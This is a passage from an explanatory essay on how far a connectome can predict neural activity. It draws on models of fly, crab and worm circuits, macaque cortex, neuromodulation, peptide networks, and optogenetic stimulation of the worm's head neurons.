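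It also matters which neurons are recorded. If the second measurement had come from a neuron with values (2, 0), it would have repeated the information about $z_1$ and left $z_2$ unknown. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory ranks neurons by how much recording them would improve predictions of the others, which could save experimenters a lot of work.

Training the student involves a difficulty that the simplified case leaves out. Experimenters usually record a neuron's output, and converting that to its input requires knowing the neuron's gain and threshold. An unrecorded neuron's output also depends on its gain and threshold, so the signals circulating in the network are easier to infer than the exact output of every cell.

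### What the theory assumes about the connectome

In this theory the student receives the correct connections, which in a recurrent network normally include a sign and a relative strength, neither of which a connectome supplies. Adjustable gains can make up for some of this missing information. If every synapse from neuron $j$ is twice as strong as the modeller thinks, doubling $\gamma_j$ corrects them all. But a gain cannot correct an error in just one of $j$'s connections, or make $j$ excite one partner and inhibit another, as glutamate may well do in the fly.

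Knowing only the signs of a network's weights may not help much at first. *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) describes a student network that is given the sign of each of a teacher network's weights and has to learn their sizes from the teacher's responses. The similarity between the two networks' weights initially fell because the sign constraint drove many of the student's weights to zero. Knowing the overall distribution of the weights adds a further constraint. For a connectome, this suggests measuring the range of synaptic strengths as well as the transmitters.

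Knowing that two neurons are not connected is also informative, since it fixes a weight at zero. Lappalainen and colleagues found that their strategy for building the fly vision model is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected. A map that misses real connections, as the fly map probably does, would wrongly set their weights to zero.

Even in the two fly circuits, the wiring came from an animal but the activity came from a simulated teacher that used the same kind of equation as the student. A real brain has gap junctions and neuromodulators, which the student may lack. Training could then distort the gains to compensate for the missing mechanism, so the student would match the recorded neurons but get others wrong. Experimenters can check for this by leaving some recorded neurons out of training and testing whether the student predicts their activity.

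### Measuring dimensionality

Since the number of recordings depends on dimensionality, an experimenter needs an estimate of it in advance. A common measure starts from the matrix of covariances between neurons. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ give the amount of variation along each independent pattern, and the dimensionality is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Two patterns with equal variation give $D = 2$. If one varies nine times as much as the other, $D$ is 100/82, or about 1.2. $D$ is therefore not a strict count of patterns, and a weak pattern that barely affects $D$ could still matter to the animal.

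*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* finds that activity recorded from over 8,000 neurons has considerably fewer dimensions than there are neurons. This gives some grounds for optimism, since neurons in the cortex fire quite asynchronously, which might suggest that the two numbers are close.

But low dimensionality may partly reflect what the animal was doing. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) examines recordings from the motor areas of monkeys reaching in eight directions, and attributes the low dimensionality of their activity to the simplicity of the task. On this account, recording more neurons during the same task would reveal little new, while a more complex task would reveal more patterns of activity. A student trained on recordings from the eight reaches might therefore predict the other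 neurons' activity during those reaches but not during other movements, such as climbing.

The length of the recording has a similar effect. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) calculates that randomly connected networks show dimensionality as low as that of real recordings after accounting for the limited recording time. A short recording includes only the patterns that happened to occur during it. So even if the theory is right, the number of neurons that seems sufficient could be too small for the animal's full range of behaviour.

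The match with random networks also means that one can infer little about the wiring from dimensionality alone. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the fly larva. It runs the larva's connectome as a network without fitting any parameters, then compares it with rewired versions that match it in the neurons' numbers of connections and in connection weights. Almost any such rewiring gives the same overall amplification, dimensionality and near-linear response, but the exact wiring determines where an input travels and which neurons dominate the network's main patterns.

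This division is useful because a researcher could get some features of the response right with a rather inaccurate map. But the larval model has no single-neuron parameters to vary, so it doesn't show that routes through the network would still work given realistic differences between cells. In the three-neuron circuit, raising B's threshold blocks the route through B without changing any connection.

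### What the wiring excludes whatever the neurons do

A modeller can look for conclusions that hold for all plausible values of the missing parameters, instead of trying to find those values. In the three-neuron circuit, suppose that A's synapses have a strength of 0.1 and each synapse from B has a strength below 0.2. C then responds whenever A is active, whether B excites or inhibits it and for any non-negative value of B's threshold.

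*ApproxBrain* (2026) applies the same idea to the question of which neurons are sufficient for a task. It looks for the cheapest set of neurons $z$ that satisfies

$$\sup_{\theta \in \mathcal{U}} D_{\text{task}}(z;\theta) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of values they might have, and $D_{\text{task}}$ measures the error on the task. The set of neurons must keep the error below $\epsilon$ even for the worst parameters in $\mathcal{U}$. The guarantee depends on $\mathcal{U}$ containing the true values, an assumption that needs to be justified with measurements. Many different sets may pass, so *ApproxBrain* proposes reporting how much they overlap and which neurons appear in nearly all of them.

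Ramaswamy and Banerjee (2018), in *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons*, assume far less about the neurons. They define a computation as turning particular trains of input spikes into a particular train of output spikes, and ask which computations a given wiring diagram can't perform with any neurons that meet a few basic conditions. They count only computations that some other wiring can perform, since otherwise the wiring wouldn't be what prevents them.

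The voltage of their neurons depends only on the input spikes of the last $\Upsilon$ milliseconds and the neuron's own spikes of the last $\rho$ milliseconds. A neuron with no recent input or output spikes returns to rest, and a neuron's own recent spikes can never make it more likely to fire. Otherwise, the voltage can depend on the inputs in almost any way. The networks are feedforward, so no signal returns to a neuron it has already passed through.

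Ramaswamy and Banerjee prove that two such neurons can perform a task that one cannot. Suppose that a neuron's memory lasts 100 milliseconds. One of its inputs spikes every 10 milliseconds, and another spikes only twice, together with the 11th and 23rd spikes of the first. The task is to fire after the 23rd spike and at no other time. A single neuron cannot do this because its input over the preceding 100 milliseconds is the same at the 11th and 23rd spikes. By the 23rd, the second input's earlier spike is 120 milliseconds old, too old to affect the neuron.

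An additional neuron solves the problem by firing on every other beat of the regular input, since each time it fires it becomes too inhibited to respond to the next regular spike. The early spike from the irregular input makes it fire out of turn, and from then on it fires on the beats it used to skip. The output neuron fires only when it receives spikes from both inputs and the additional neuron at once, which never happens before this shift but does happen afterward, at the 23rd beat.

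A second theorem concerns networks with at least three inputs in which no neuron before the output neuron receives signals, directly or indirectly, from all of them. However many neurons such a network has, it cannot perform some computations that a network of two neurons can. The proof uses a long input pattern in which the inputs take turns spiking. The pattern is played twice, and the output neuron must spike only at the end of the second playing. Each neuron that feeds the output neuron receives no signals from at least one input, so during that input's turn it goes without spikes for long enough to lose its memory of what came before. The output neuron is therefore in the same state at the end of both playings and cannot spike only at the end of the second.

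A researcher could check for this property by tracing pathways in a connectome, without knowing the sign or strength of any synapse. However, the exclusion applies only to performing the computation on patterns of every length, so a network whose neurons have long enough memories might still succeed on the patterns an animal encounters.

Ramaswamy and Banerjee also prove that, under their assumptions, every feedforward network, whatever its size or number of steps, has an equivalent with at most two neurons on any path from input to output. This limits the whole approach, because the number of steps in a longer pathway rules out nothing by itself. The result is plausible because the assumptions restrict neurons so little that one cell may do work that would take many cells in a real brain. Ruling out more would require measuring neurons to set tighter limits on what each one can do.

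The theorems exclude gap junctions, neuromodulators, random variation and neurons that fire when inhibition ends. A gap junction could bypass the chemical wiring. The proofs also depend on memory being lost, but a slow neuromodulator or feedback loops, which are common in brains, could preserve it. An impossibility proof for the chemical feedforward part of a circuit may therefore not apply to the circuit in the animal.

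### Using activity to correct the anatomy

Researchers can also use activity to find errors in the anatomical data. In *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) did this with a model of the 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex. They use "connectome" to mean more than a map of individual neurons, because their data give the average number of connections between populations, such as the excitatory cells in one layer of one area and those in another.

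In most areas of the model built from these data, the excitatory cells in layers 5 and 6 were almost silent, unlike those in real cortex. Increasing the outside input to these cells by a few per cent made the network excessively active. Schuecker and colleagues wanted every population to fire at 0.05 to 30 spikes per second, which is a very loose requirement.

They used a mean-field theory, which replaces individual spikes with the average firing rate $\nu_i$ of each population. A steady state is one in which the rates reproduce themselves:

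$$\nu_i = \Phi_i(\nu, A)$$

where $\Phi_i$ gives a population's firing rate from its input and $A$ contains the model's parameters. The network had a quiet steady state and a highly active one, with an unstable steady state on the boundary between them. More outside input moved the boundary closer to the quiet state, so that the network tipped over more easily. Schuecker and colleagues calculated which connections to weaken in order to move the boundary back.

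An example with a single population shows why this can work. Suppose each neuron receives as many connections from outside the population as from within it, and the population has an unstable state at 20 spikes per second and a quiet state at 1. Raising the rate of the outside inputs by 1 spike per second adds the same drive in both states. Removing 5 per cent of the internal connections cancels this extra drive in the unstable state, because 5 per cent of 20 is 1. In the quiet state, the removal cancels only a twentieth of the extra drive, so the neurons keep nearly all of it.

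In the full model, the first round of corrections changed the average number of incoming connections by 2.3 per cent, mainly by weakening a loop between two frontal areas, area 46 and the frontal eye field. After four rounds the change was 11.3 per cent, and 35 of the 603 connections between areas had disappeared. Many of these had little evidence behind them, since 83 per cent rested on a single tracer injection, compared with 59 per cent of all connections. The average changes were smaller than the variation between anatomical measurements.

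In simulations with the corrected connections, the average rate of excitatory cells rose from 0.09 to 3.0 spikes per second in layer 5 and from nearly zero to 0.4 in layer 6. The rates of all populations were within the required range. But these simulations also had more outside input and weaker inhibition than the original model, so the corrected connections don't account for the whole improvement.

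Realistic rates also do not prove that the corrected anatomy is right. Schuecker and colleagues adjusted the numbers of connections, but they note that the same method could adjust synaptic strengths, for which there are few data. They also gave all the neurons the same simple properties and left out processes that stabilise real cortex, such as the drop in a neuron's firing after sustained activity. If one of these processes keeps the real network stable, the method would compensate for its absence by weakening connections that are in fact strong. Areas outside the model might likewise stabilise the two frontal areas in the suspect loop. More tracing between these two areas could show whether their coupling is as weak as the corrected model requires.

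## Experiments on small circuits whose output changes while the wiring stays the same

In theory, one wiring diagram can produce many patterns of activity. Experimenters have seen this in living tissue, most clearly in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. The ganglion keeps producing its rhythms in a dish after researchers remove it from the animal. They mapped its connections by recording from the neurons, so their map shows whether each chemical synapse excites or inhibits (within the ganglion, all of them inhibit). A connectome made by electron microscopy doesn't include this information.

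### The crab's two stomach rhythms

The pyloric rhythm, which controls the filtering of food, has a cycle of about one second and normally runs all the time. The gastric mill rhythm, which controls chewing, has a cycle of about ten seconds and starts only when modulatory neurons or sensory signals activate it.

In the pyloric rhythm, a group of pacemaker neurons fires a burst of spikes that inhibits two other types of neuron, LP and PY. When the burst ends, these neurons rebound, firing because the inhibition has stopped. LP fires first, then PY, and then the pacemakers fire again.

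This would be hard to predict from the wiring map. Some pairs of neurons in the ganglion inhibit each other and also share an electrical synapse, which tends to pull their voltages together, and the map doesn't show which effect is stronger. The neurons also don't divide neatly into one group for filtering and another for chewing, since many switch between the rhythms.

Neuromodulators reach the ganglion through the blood or from neurons in neighbouring ganglia, as *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* describes. The axons of those neurons all arrive through one nerve. Experimenters can remove this source of modulators by cutting the nerve, which leaves every connection within the ganglion in place. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending*, found that within 30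 minutes of the removal, the pyloric rhythm slowed and its neurons fired at different points in the cycle than before.

After the cut, the rhythm sometimes fails, as it did in seven of the 19 ganglia tested in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (Gnanabharathi, Fahoum and Blitz, 2024). The synapses still work. In *Neuromodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Neuronal Output*, Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2022) recorded from a ganglion whose rhythm had deteriorated and found that each LP spike still produced a response in the pacemaker neurons.

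### Following a peptide from receptor to output

Proctolin, one of the peptides that act on this circuit, binds to a G-protein-coupled receptor on the LP neuron. The receptor starts a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than acting as a channel itself. These reactions activate a current of positive ions into the neuron, which raises LP's voltage so that a weaker input can take it past its threshold.

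Schneider and colleagues measured the effect on LP neurons that they had isolated from the rest of the circuit. They cut the nerve that brings in modulators, blocked most of LP's synapses with a drug and silenced the neurons that could still affect it. Then they injected steady currents of up to 5 nanoamperes and measured how fast LP fired. They described the firing rate $F$ with the curve

$$F(I) = a\,(I - I_0)^b, \qquad 0 \le b \le 1$$

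where $I$ is the injected current, $I_0$ is the current at which the neuron starts to fire, and $a$ and $b$ determine how the rate rises from there. Proctolin significantly changed this curve, so LP responded differently to the same input.

LP is a motor neuron whose spikes go directly to a stomach muscle, so a change in its firing changes the ganglion's output. LP also inhibits the pacemakers, so proctolin can affect the timing of the whole rhythm through LP. In the neuron equation, proctolin changes the threshold $\theta$ and how activity grows above it, but not the synapse counts $N$.

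Proctolin also made LP neurons from different crabs respond more alike, although the current it activates varied between animals about as much as the neuron's other currents. Adding a second peptide that activates the same current didn't reduce the differences further. A modeller who measured neurons in a dish without their usual modulators might therefore overestimate how much animals differ.

A different peptide, Gly¹-SIFamide, makes two neurons take part in a second rhythm. The crab's two LPG neurons normally fire only in the pyloric rhythm because electrical synapses connect them to the pacemakers. When Gnanabharathi and colleagues bathed the ganglion in the peptide, the LPG neurons also began to fire long, slow bursts in time with the chewing rhythm. They continued to fire short pyloric bursts in between.

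This affected the pyloric rhythm too. Its cycles became shorter during LPG's slow bursts and longer while IC, another neuron in the chewing rhythm, was firing. Both effects disappeared when the researchers killed the LPG neurons with light. They concluded that LPG's slow bursts speed up the pacemakers through the electrical synapses, and that IC probably slows the pacemakers indirectly, by inhibiting LPG.

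The explanation uses only connections already on the map. But the electrical synapses between LPG and the pacemakers pass current more easily towards LPG than away from it. Someone who knew this might well have guessed that LPG would have little effect on the pacemakers.

To get these results, the team also had to silence LP, because the peptide in the bath excites LP, which inhibits LPG. *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons* explains that in the living crab, the neuron that releases the peptide also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP and so prevents this problem. Bathing a circuit in a modulator can therefore have a different effect from activating the neuron that normally releases it.

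Modulators also change the effective strength of synapses. Every synapse in the stomatogastric ganglion can be modulated. Some have no functional effect under one mixture of modulators but become effective under another, although an anatomist would count the same synapses in both cases.

The combined effect of several modulators isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. *Three members of a peptide family are differentially distributed* reports that in the leech, octopamine and serotonin each promote swimming when applied alone but suppress it when applied together. In the spiny lobster, the response of one stomach circuit to proctolin depends on whether the circuit has already been exposed to another peptide. The modulator state $m$ in the neuron equation would therefore have to include the mixture of modulators and some of its history. The circuit's response changes while its wiring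 stays fixed, much as a language model's response changes with the preceding text while its weights stay fixed.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how many different combinations of neuronal and synaptic properties would produce the same rhythm.

They simulated a simplified pyloric circuit with three neurons: one that stood for the pacemaker group, one LP and one PY. Seven inhibitory synapses connected them. The team prepared five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different amounts of various ion channels. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. A strength of 0 is the same as no synapse, while 100 is enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed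 for as long as the input lasts. The number of possible circuits is

$$\underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synaptic strengths}} \times \underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neurons}} = 20{,}250{,}000$$

and they simulated all of them, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

They then applied two tests. In the first, all three neurons had to burst regularly, the pacemaker had to stop before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. The second test used recordings from 99 lobsters, which have a similar circuit. The team measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length and burst length, and required each to lie within two standard deviations of the lobster average. The cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

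| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobster range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the stricter test had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. Prinz and colleagues also picked three successful circuits, one each with a short, medium and long cycle, and gathered the circuits within 10 per cent of each on all 15 features, which gave groups of 534, 633 and 207. Even within these groups, the strengths of most synapses covered the whole range.

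The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in animals, so the constraint found in the simulation was real.

The neurons' own properties mattered as well as the synapses. In one set of examples, the circuits had identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. One produced a normal rhythm, another had its bursts in the wrong order, and in a third LP fired continuously while the other two neurons were silent. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a follow-up study, added a neuromodulatory current to the model and tested 100 sets of parameters. It found that changing the neurons' intrinsic conductances disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synaptic ones. This makes it harder to predict a rhythm from a connectome,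 because electron microscopy gives some evidence about the strength of synapses but very little about the neurons' intrinsic conductances.

The figure of 2.2 per cent is not an estimate of how often a random circuit would work, because Prinz and colleagues started with neurons that already behaved realistically in isolation. All five pacemakers, for example, had a natural cycle of about 1.5 seconds. Less realistic neurons would probably have lowered the pass rate, and a different choice of synaptic strengths would also have changed it. The test also required only one rhythm under one set of conditions. A real circuit must also respond properly to its modulators, and Prinz and colleagues say this requirement might rule out many of the combinations that passed.

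It is also unclear whether real animals use this freedom. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is a suitable way to find out. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) took living neurons of four types from the stomatogastric ganglion and connected each to the same simulated neuron through computer-generated synapses. They report that synaptic interactions can compensate for differences in the neurons' excitability. This supports the idea that dissimilar neurons can do the same job, but the experimenters set the synaptic strengths, so the result doesn't show which combinations occur in animals.

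### Inferring the rhythm from the wiring, and the reverse

The modulator experiments imply that knowing a circuit's wiring isn't enough to work out which rhythm it is producing. The simulations imply that knowing the rhythm as well isn't enough to work out the strengths of the synapses or the excitability of the neurons. Recording a circuit's normal output is therefore a poor way to fill in the values missing from its connectome.

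Measuring the values directly is better, but researchers usually have to combine measurements from several animals, and averages can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's effect on its partner is its excitability multiplied by the strength of its synapse. If one crab has values of 1 and 4 and another has 4 and 1, the effect is 4 in both. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, which give an effect of 6.25. A model built from the averages would be wrong for both crabs, even if every measurement were perfect. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure both values in the same animal or find out how they vary together.

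A modeller who only wants to reproduce the rhythm could use any of the 452,516 successful simulated circuits, without finding the values of a particular lobster. As with the three-neuron circuits earlier, though, such a model could still mispredict how a drug or the loss of a neuron would affect the rhythm.

### Bargmann and Marder on circuits hidden in the map

In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), the neuroscientist Cornelia Bargmann argued more generally that a wiring diagram contains several circuits, and that modulators and sensory context determine which are active. In 2013 she and Marder developed the argument with evidence from the crab, the worm and the vertebrate retina.

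One of their examples is ADL, a sensory neuron in the worm, which detects a pheromone. Its chemical synapses lead to several neurons that make the worm avoid the pheromone. But ADL also has gap junctions with a neuron called RMG, as do several other sensory neurons, and together these neurons make worms gather in groups. The same pheromone signal can therefore push the worm towards opposite behaviours, depending on which route has more influence.

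The peptide receptor NPR-1 affects the balance between the two routes. When it is active, it inhibits RMG and effectively shuts down the route through the gap junctions, but ADL can still make the worm avoid the pheromone through chemical synapses. When the receptor is less active, signals through RMG have more influence and the worm is more likely to join others. A perfect connectome would show both routes, but not which had more influence in a particular worm.

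The worm's response to touch gives little support for the idea that the route with more synapses usually determines the behavior. The neurons that detect touch on the tail, called PLM, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. When researchers killed candidate neurons with a laser, they found that only one of those classes, PVC, was essential for the response. PLM connects to PVC through only two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touch on the head, the key connection accounts for two of 58 synapses.

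These experiments show that a researcher who ranked connections by synapse count would have started with the wrong ones. The synapses that seemed unnecessary may still be useful. If two neurons can do the same job, killing either one may have no visible effect, and synapses that don't matter for touch may matter for something else. Bargmann and Marder reported that biologists had found functions for more than 60 per cent of the worm's neuron types, but did not know what most of the connections did.

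Evidence from the retina suggests that this isn't limited to small invertebrates. Around dawn, some of the retina's neurons release dopamine, which closes gap junctions in the pathway for night vision. Signals from the cells that detect dim light then have less effect on the retina's output to the brain, though a map of its neurons and synapses would look the same day and night.

Bargmann and Marder expected the new connectomes to be valuable, especially when combined with recordings and information about the molecules in each cell. But they objected to the idea that one could work out how a circuit functions just by inspecting its anatomy. They also doubted that a model with every connection would help much if it needed an enormous number of assumptions about everything else, and worried that such a model might be as hard to understand as the brain.

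### Mapping where peptides could act in the worm

If modulators select between circuits, it would help to know which modulators can act on which neurons. The worm has at least 159 neuropeptide genes, which produce more than 300 peptides, and about 150 genes for known or likely peptide receptors. Nobody knew which peptides acted on most of these receptors.

In *System-wide mapping of peptide-GPCR interactions in C. elegans*, Beets, Zels and colleagues (2023) tested more than 55,000 possible pairings of peptides and receptors. They put the receptors into cultured cells, exposed the cells to one peptide after another and checked for a response. In 461 pairs, the peptide activated the receptor. Some peptides activated several receptors, and some receptors responded to several peptides.

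Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, used these results to draw a network. They kept only the pairs that responded to fairly low concentrations of peptide, which left 92 combinations of a peptide gene and a receptor gene. They then looked up which neurons had each gene active and which neurons had branches near one another. The number of possible peptide signals from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is

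$$P_{ij} = S_{ij} \sum_{k=1}^{92} L_{kj}\,R_{ki}$$

where $L_{kj}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ makes the peptide in combination $k$, $R_{ki}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ makes the receptor, and $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the two neurons are close enough for the peptide to travel between them. Each of these is otherwise 0.

The team considered several limits on how far a peptide could travel. In the short-range version of the network, both neurons must have branches in the same nerve bundle. In the mid-range version, they need only have branches in the same part of the body, such as the head or tail.

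| Network | Share of possible connections present |
|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Peptides, short range | 34% |
| Peptides, mid range | 44% |

The peptide network is therefore at least 13 times as dense as the synaptic one. Only about 5 per cent of the short-range peptide connections join neurons that also share a chemical synapse. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they have many possible incoming and outgoing peptide connections. The neurons of the feeding organ look almost separate from the rest of the nervous system in the synaptic map, but in the mid-range peptide network they receive at least 90 per cent of their possible peptide signals from outside the organ. One pair of neuron types has 18 different peptide–receptor combinations between them, the most of any pair.

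Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred these possible signals from biochemistry, gene activity and anatomy, and did not observe them in living worms. Like a molecular label, an active peptide gene shows only which neurons could send a signal. The receptor data come from cells in a dish, and according to *Family of FLP Peptides in Caenorhabditis elegans and Related Nematodes*, differences in how strongly peptides bind to receptors may be an artefact of such tests.

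The distance limits also depend on an inference. To choose them, the team examined 23 receptors that each respond to one peptide. For 21 of these, at least one neuron with the receptor did not touch any neuron that makes the peptide, which the team took as evidence that peptides travel beyond neighbouring cells. The inference is reasonable, and recordings of some peptides support it, but it assumes that neurons use the receptors they make and that no undiscovered peptide activates those receptors.

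The network probably also misses some connections, because it includes only 51 of the roughly 150 receptors and its strict cut-off for gene activity probably leaves out some neurons. The number of possible connections could be considerably higher, even if the worm uses only a small fraction of them at any one time.

### How far the wiring limits the options

A defender of connectomes can accept most of this and reply that modulators only switch a circuit between activity patterns that its wiring allows, so the map is necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding the circuit. The crab experiments partly support this. Gly¹-SIFamide made LPG join the chewing rhythm, but LPG then influenced the pacemakers through existing electrical synapses. The researchers also needed the map to decide which neurons to silence. The worm's wiring diagram guided the laser experiments on touch, though it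 didn't show which connections would matter.

The wiring left a wide range of outputs possible in the simulations by Prinz and colleagues. Eighty per cent of the circuits failed even the test of burst order, and they failed in very different ways. Each of the seven synapses was also absent from some of the circuits that passed the stricter test, so a synapse's presence on the map doesn't mean that the rhythm depends on it. Prinz and colleagues caution that all their model neurons behaved regularly in isolation, and that some of the apparently dispensable synapses might be needed to keep the rhythm stable if the neurons were less regular.

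The peptide maps create a more basic difficulty for the reply, since a peptide can carry a signal between two neurons with no synapse between them. Such a signal travels by a route that isn't among the options in the synaptic map. The reply is more convincing if "wiring" includes gap junctions and possible peptide routes, but a map containing a third or more of all possible connections rules out much less than one containing 2.5 per cent. To find out which possible peptide signals affect activity, researchers have to record from living worms, including mutants that can't release peptides normally.

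## Stimulating worm neurons one by one and comparing the responses with the wiring

An experimenter can test what a connection does in a living worm by activating one neuron and seeing which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, did this for most of the neurons in the worm's head. Earlier studies had compared the worm's wiring with its neurons' spontaneous activity. One such study, in 2021, found no correlation between wiring and activity, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, and an independent team got the same result a year later. Spontaneous activity is hard to interpret because two neurons that become active together may be driving each other or responding to a third, and a neuron that stays silent provides no information about its connections.

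### One neuron every 30 seconds

The team engineered worms so that every neuron had a light-sensitive system that activates it, a protein that glows more brightly as calcium in the neuron rises, and coloured labels that help identify it. Calcium usually rises when a neuron becomes active, so the glow is an indirect measure of activity.

A drug and tiny plastic beads held each worm almost still, though it stayed awake. Every 30 seconds, a computer picked a neuron, mostly at random, and aimed a laser at it for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The team chose pulses that raised calcium about as much as a natural odour does. A microscope scanned the whole head twice a second.

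A 40-minute recording allows only 80 stimulations, so the team combined data from 113 worms. This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. They observed some pairs only once and others up to 59 times. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026), which reuses the data, lists 168 stimulated neurons and 23,264 pairs after excluding each neuron's pairing with itself.

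### Estimating direction, sign, strength and timing

The direction of a signal follows from the design, because the experimenters choose where it starts. A's effect on B and B's effect on A are separate measurements. For strength, Randi and colleagues used the relative change in brightness:

$$\frac{\Delta F}{F_0} = \frac{F_{\text{after}} - F_0}{F_0}$$

Here $F_0$ is the responding neuron's brightness in the 30 seconds before the stimulus, and $F_{\text{after}}$ is its average brightness in the 30 seconds afterwards. A rise indicates excitation and a fall indicates inhibition. The team discarded trials in which the stimulated neuron itself did not respond.

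Calcium also fluctuates without any stimulus, so the team made control recordings with the laser off. They called a pair "functionally connected" if its responses differed reliably from the controls, and set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of the accepted pairs should be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed. A second test classed pairs as confidently unconnected if it showed that any difference from the controls was smaller than 1.2 standard deviations. Many pairs passed neither test, so failing the first doesn't show that no signal passes between the two neurons.

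For timing, the team estimated a kernel $k_{ij}$ for each response:

$$\Delta F_i(t) = \int_0^{\infty} k_{ij}(s)\,\Delta F_j(t-s)\,ds$$

The kernel describes how much the activity of neuron $j$ from $s$ seconds ago contributes to the activity of neuron $i$ now. The team built each kernel from decaying exponentials. A single exponential describes a response that starts immediately and then fades. Convolving two exponentials delays the peak, by one second if both have a time constant of one second.

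Responses varied considerably between trials and between worms, and for some pairs of neurons even the sign changed. About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active, and the worms' neurons showed very little spontaneous activity during the recordings.

### How far the wiring predicted the responses

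The responses broadly agreed with the wiring. Neurons joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, and the functionally connected pairs were 2.1 steps apart on average. Some predictions for individual pairs were also correct. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which inhibits its partner OLL through a channel that OLL makes. As expected, activating SAAD on the left side inhibited OLL on the right.

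However, the team confidently judged a large fraction of the directly wired pairs to be unconnected in the recordings. Two of the team's choices may exaggerate this mismatch. They counted a pair as wired if even one contact appeared in any of four mapped worms, so some of these connections may be absent from most worms. The limit of 1.2 standard deviations was also arbitrary, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge, and a weak response could fall within it.

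A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, whereas a response can arrive by any route. To compare like with like, the team simulated the whole network. They took the connections from the four maps, inferred the signs from gene activity and made common assumptions about the neurons' electrical properties. They then activated one simulated neuron at a time and compared the peak voltage change $x$ in each of the others with the measured response $y$, using

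$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - m x)^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $m$ converts voltage into brightness and $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions give an $R^2$ of 1. Predicting the average response for every pair gives 0.

The simulation scored below 0. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger responses, but it also predicted almost no response in some pairs that responded strongly. Wrong assumptions about the signs and strengths of the connections could explain this, so the team fitted both to the measured responses, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor.

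They also tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured kernels did best. The comparison favours the kernels to some extent, since they were derived from the same kind of calcium signal being predicted. The kernels also did much better when the team drove the activity from six neurons chosen to give the best match. Still, the result suggests that measuring responses captures something the connectome-based simulation lacked.

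### Worms that cannot release peptides normally

Peptides could account for some of the missing signals. Neurons store them in dense-core vesicles, which need a protein called UNC-31 to release their contents efficiently. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms missing most of the *unc-31* gene. The mutation also disrupts the release of monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin, so it doesn't isolate the effect of peptides.

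Many functional connections survived, as expected if they depend on synapses. But a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and the responses matched the wiring slightly better, though still poorly.

The neuron RID is the clearest example. It releases peptides and has only a few, weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID in ordinary worms produced strong responses in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB, but these responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three neurons make receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps, and each route relies on a synapse with a single contact that appears in only one of the four maps. Such routes probably could not produce a strong and repeatable response.

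The team then found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but, with high confidence, not in the mutants. Most of these pairs had a matching peptide and receptor. One such pair was M3L and URYVL, which have no direct connection. Signals within the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as those between other functionally connected neurons, and some took less than a second. In these cases peptides seem to act much like ordinary neurotransmitters, in addition to their slower role of changing a neuron's excitability.

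For most of the 53 pairs, though, the experiment can't distinguish a peptide that carries the signal from one that keeps a wired route working. If a peptide normally makes a neuron halfway along the route more excitable, removing it would also abolish the response at the end. The search could also miss peptide signals, because a pair connected by both a peptide route and a synaptic route might still respond in the mutant. The true number of pairs that signal by peptide could therefore be lower or higher than 53.

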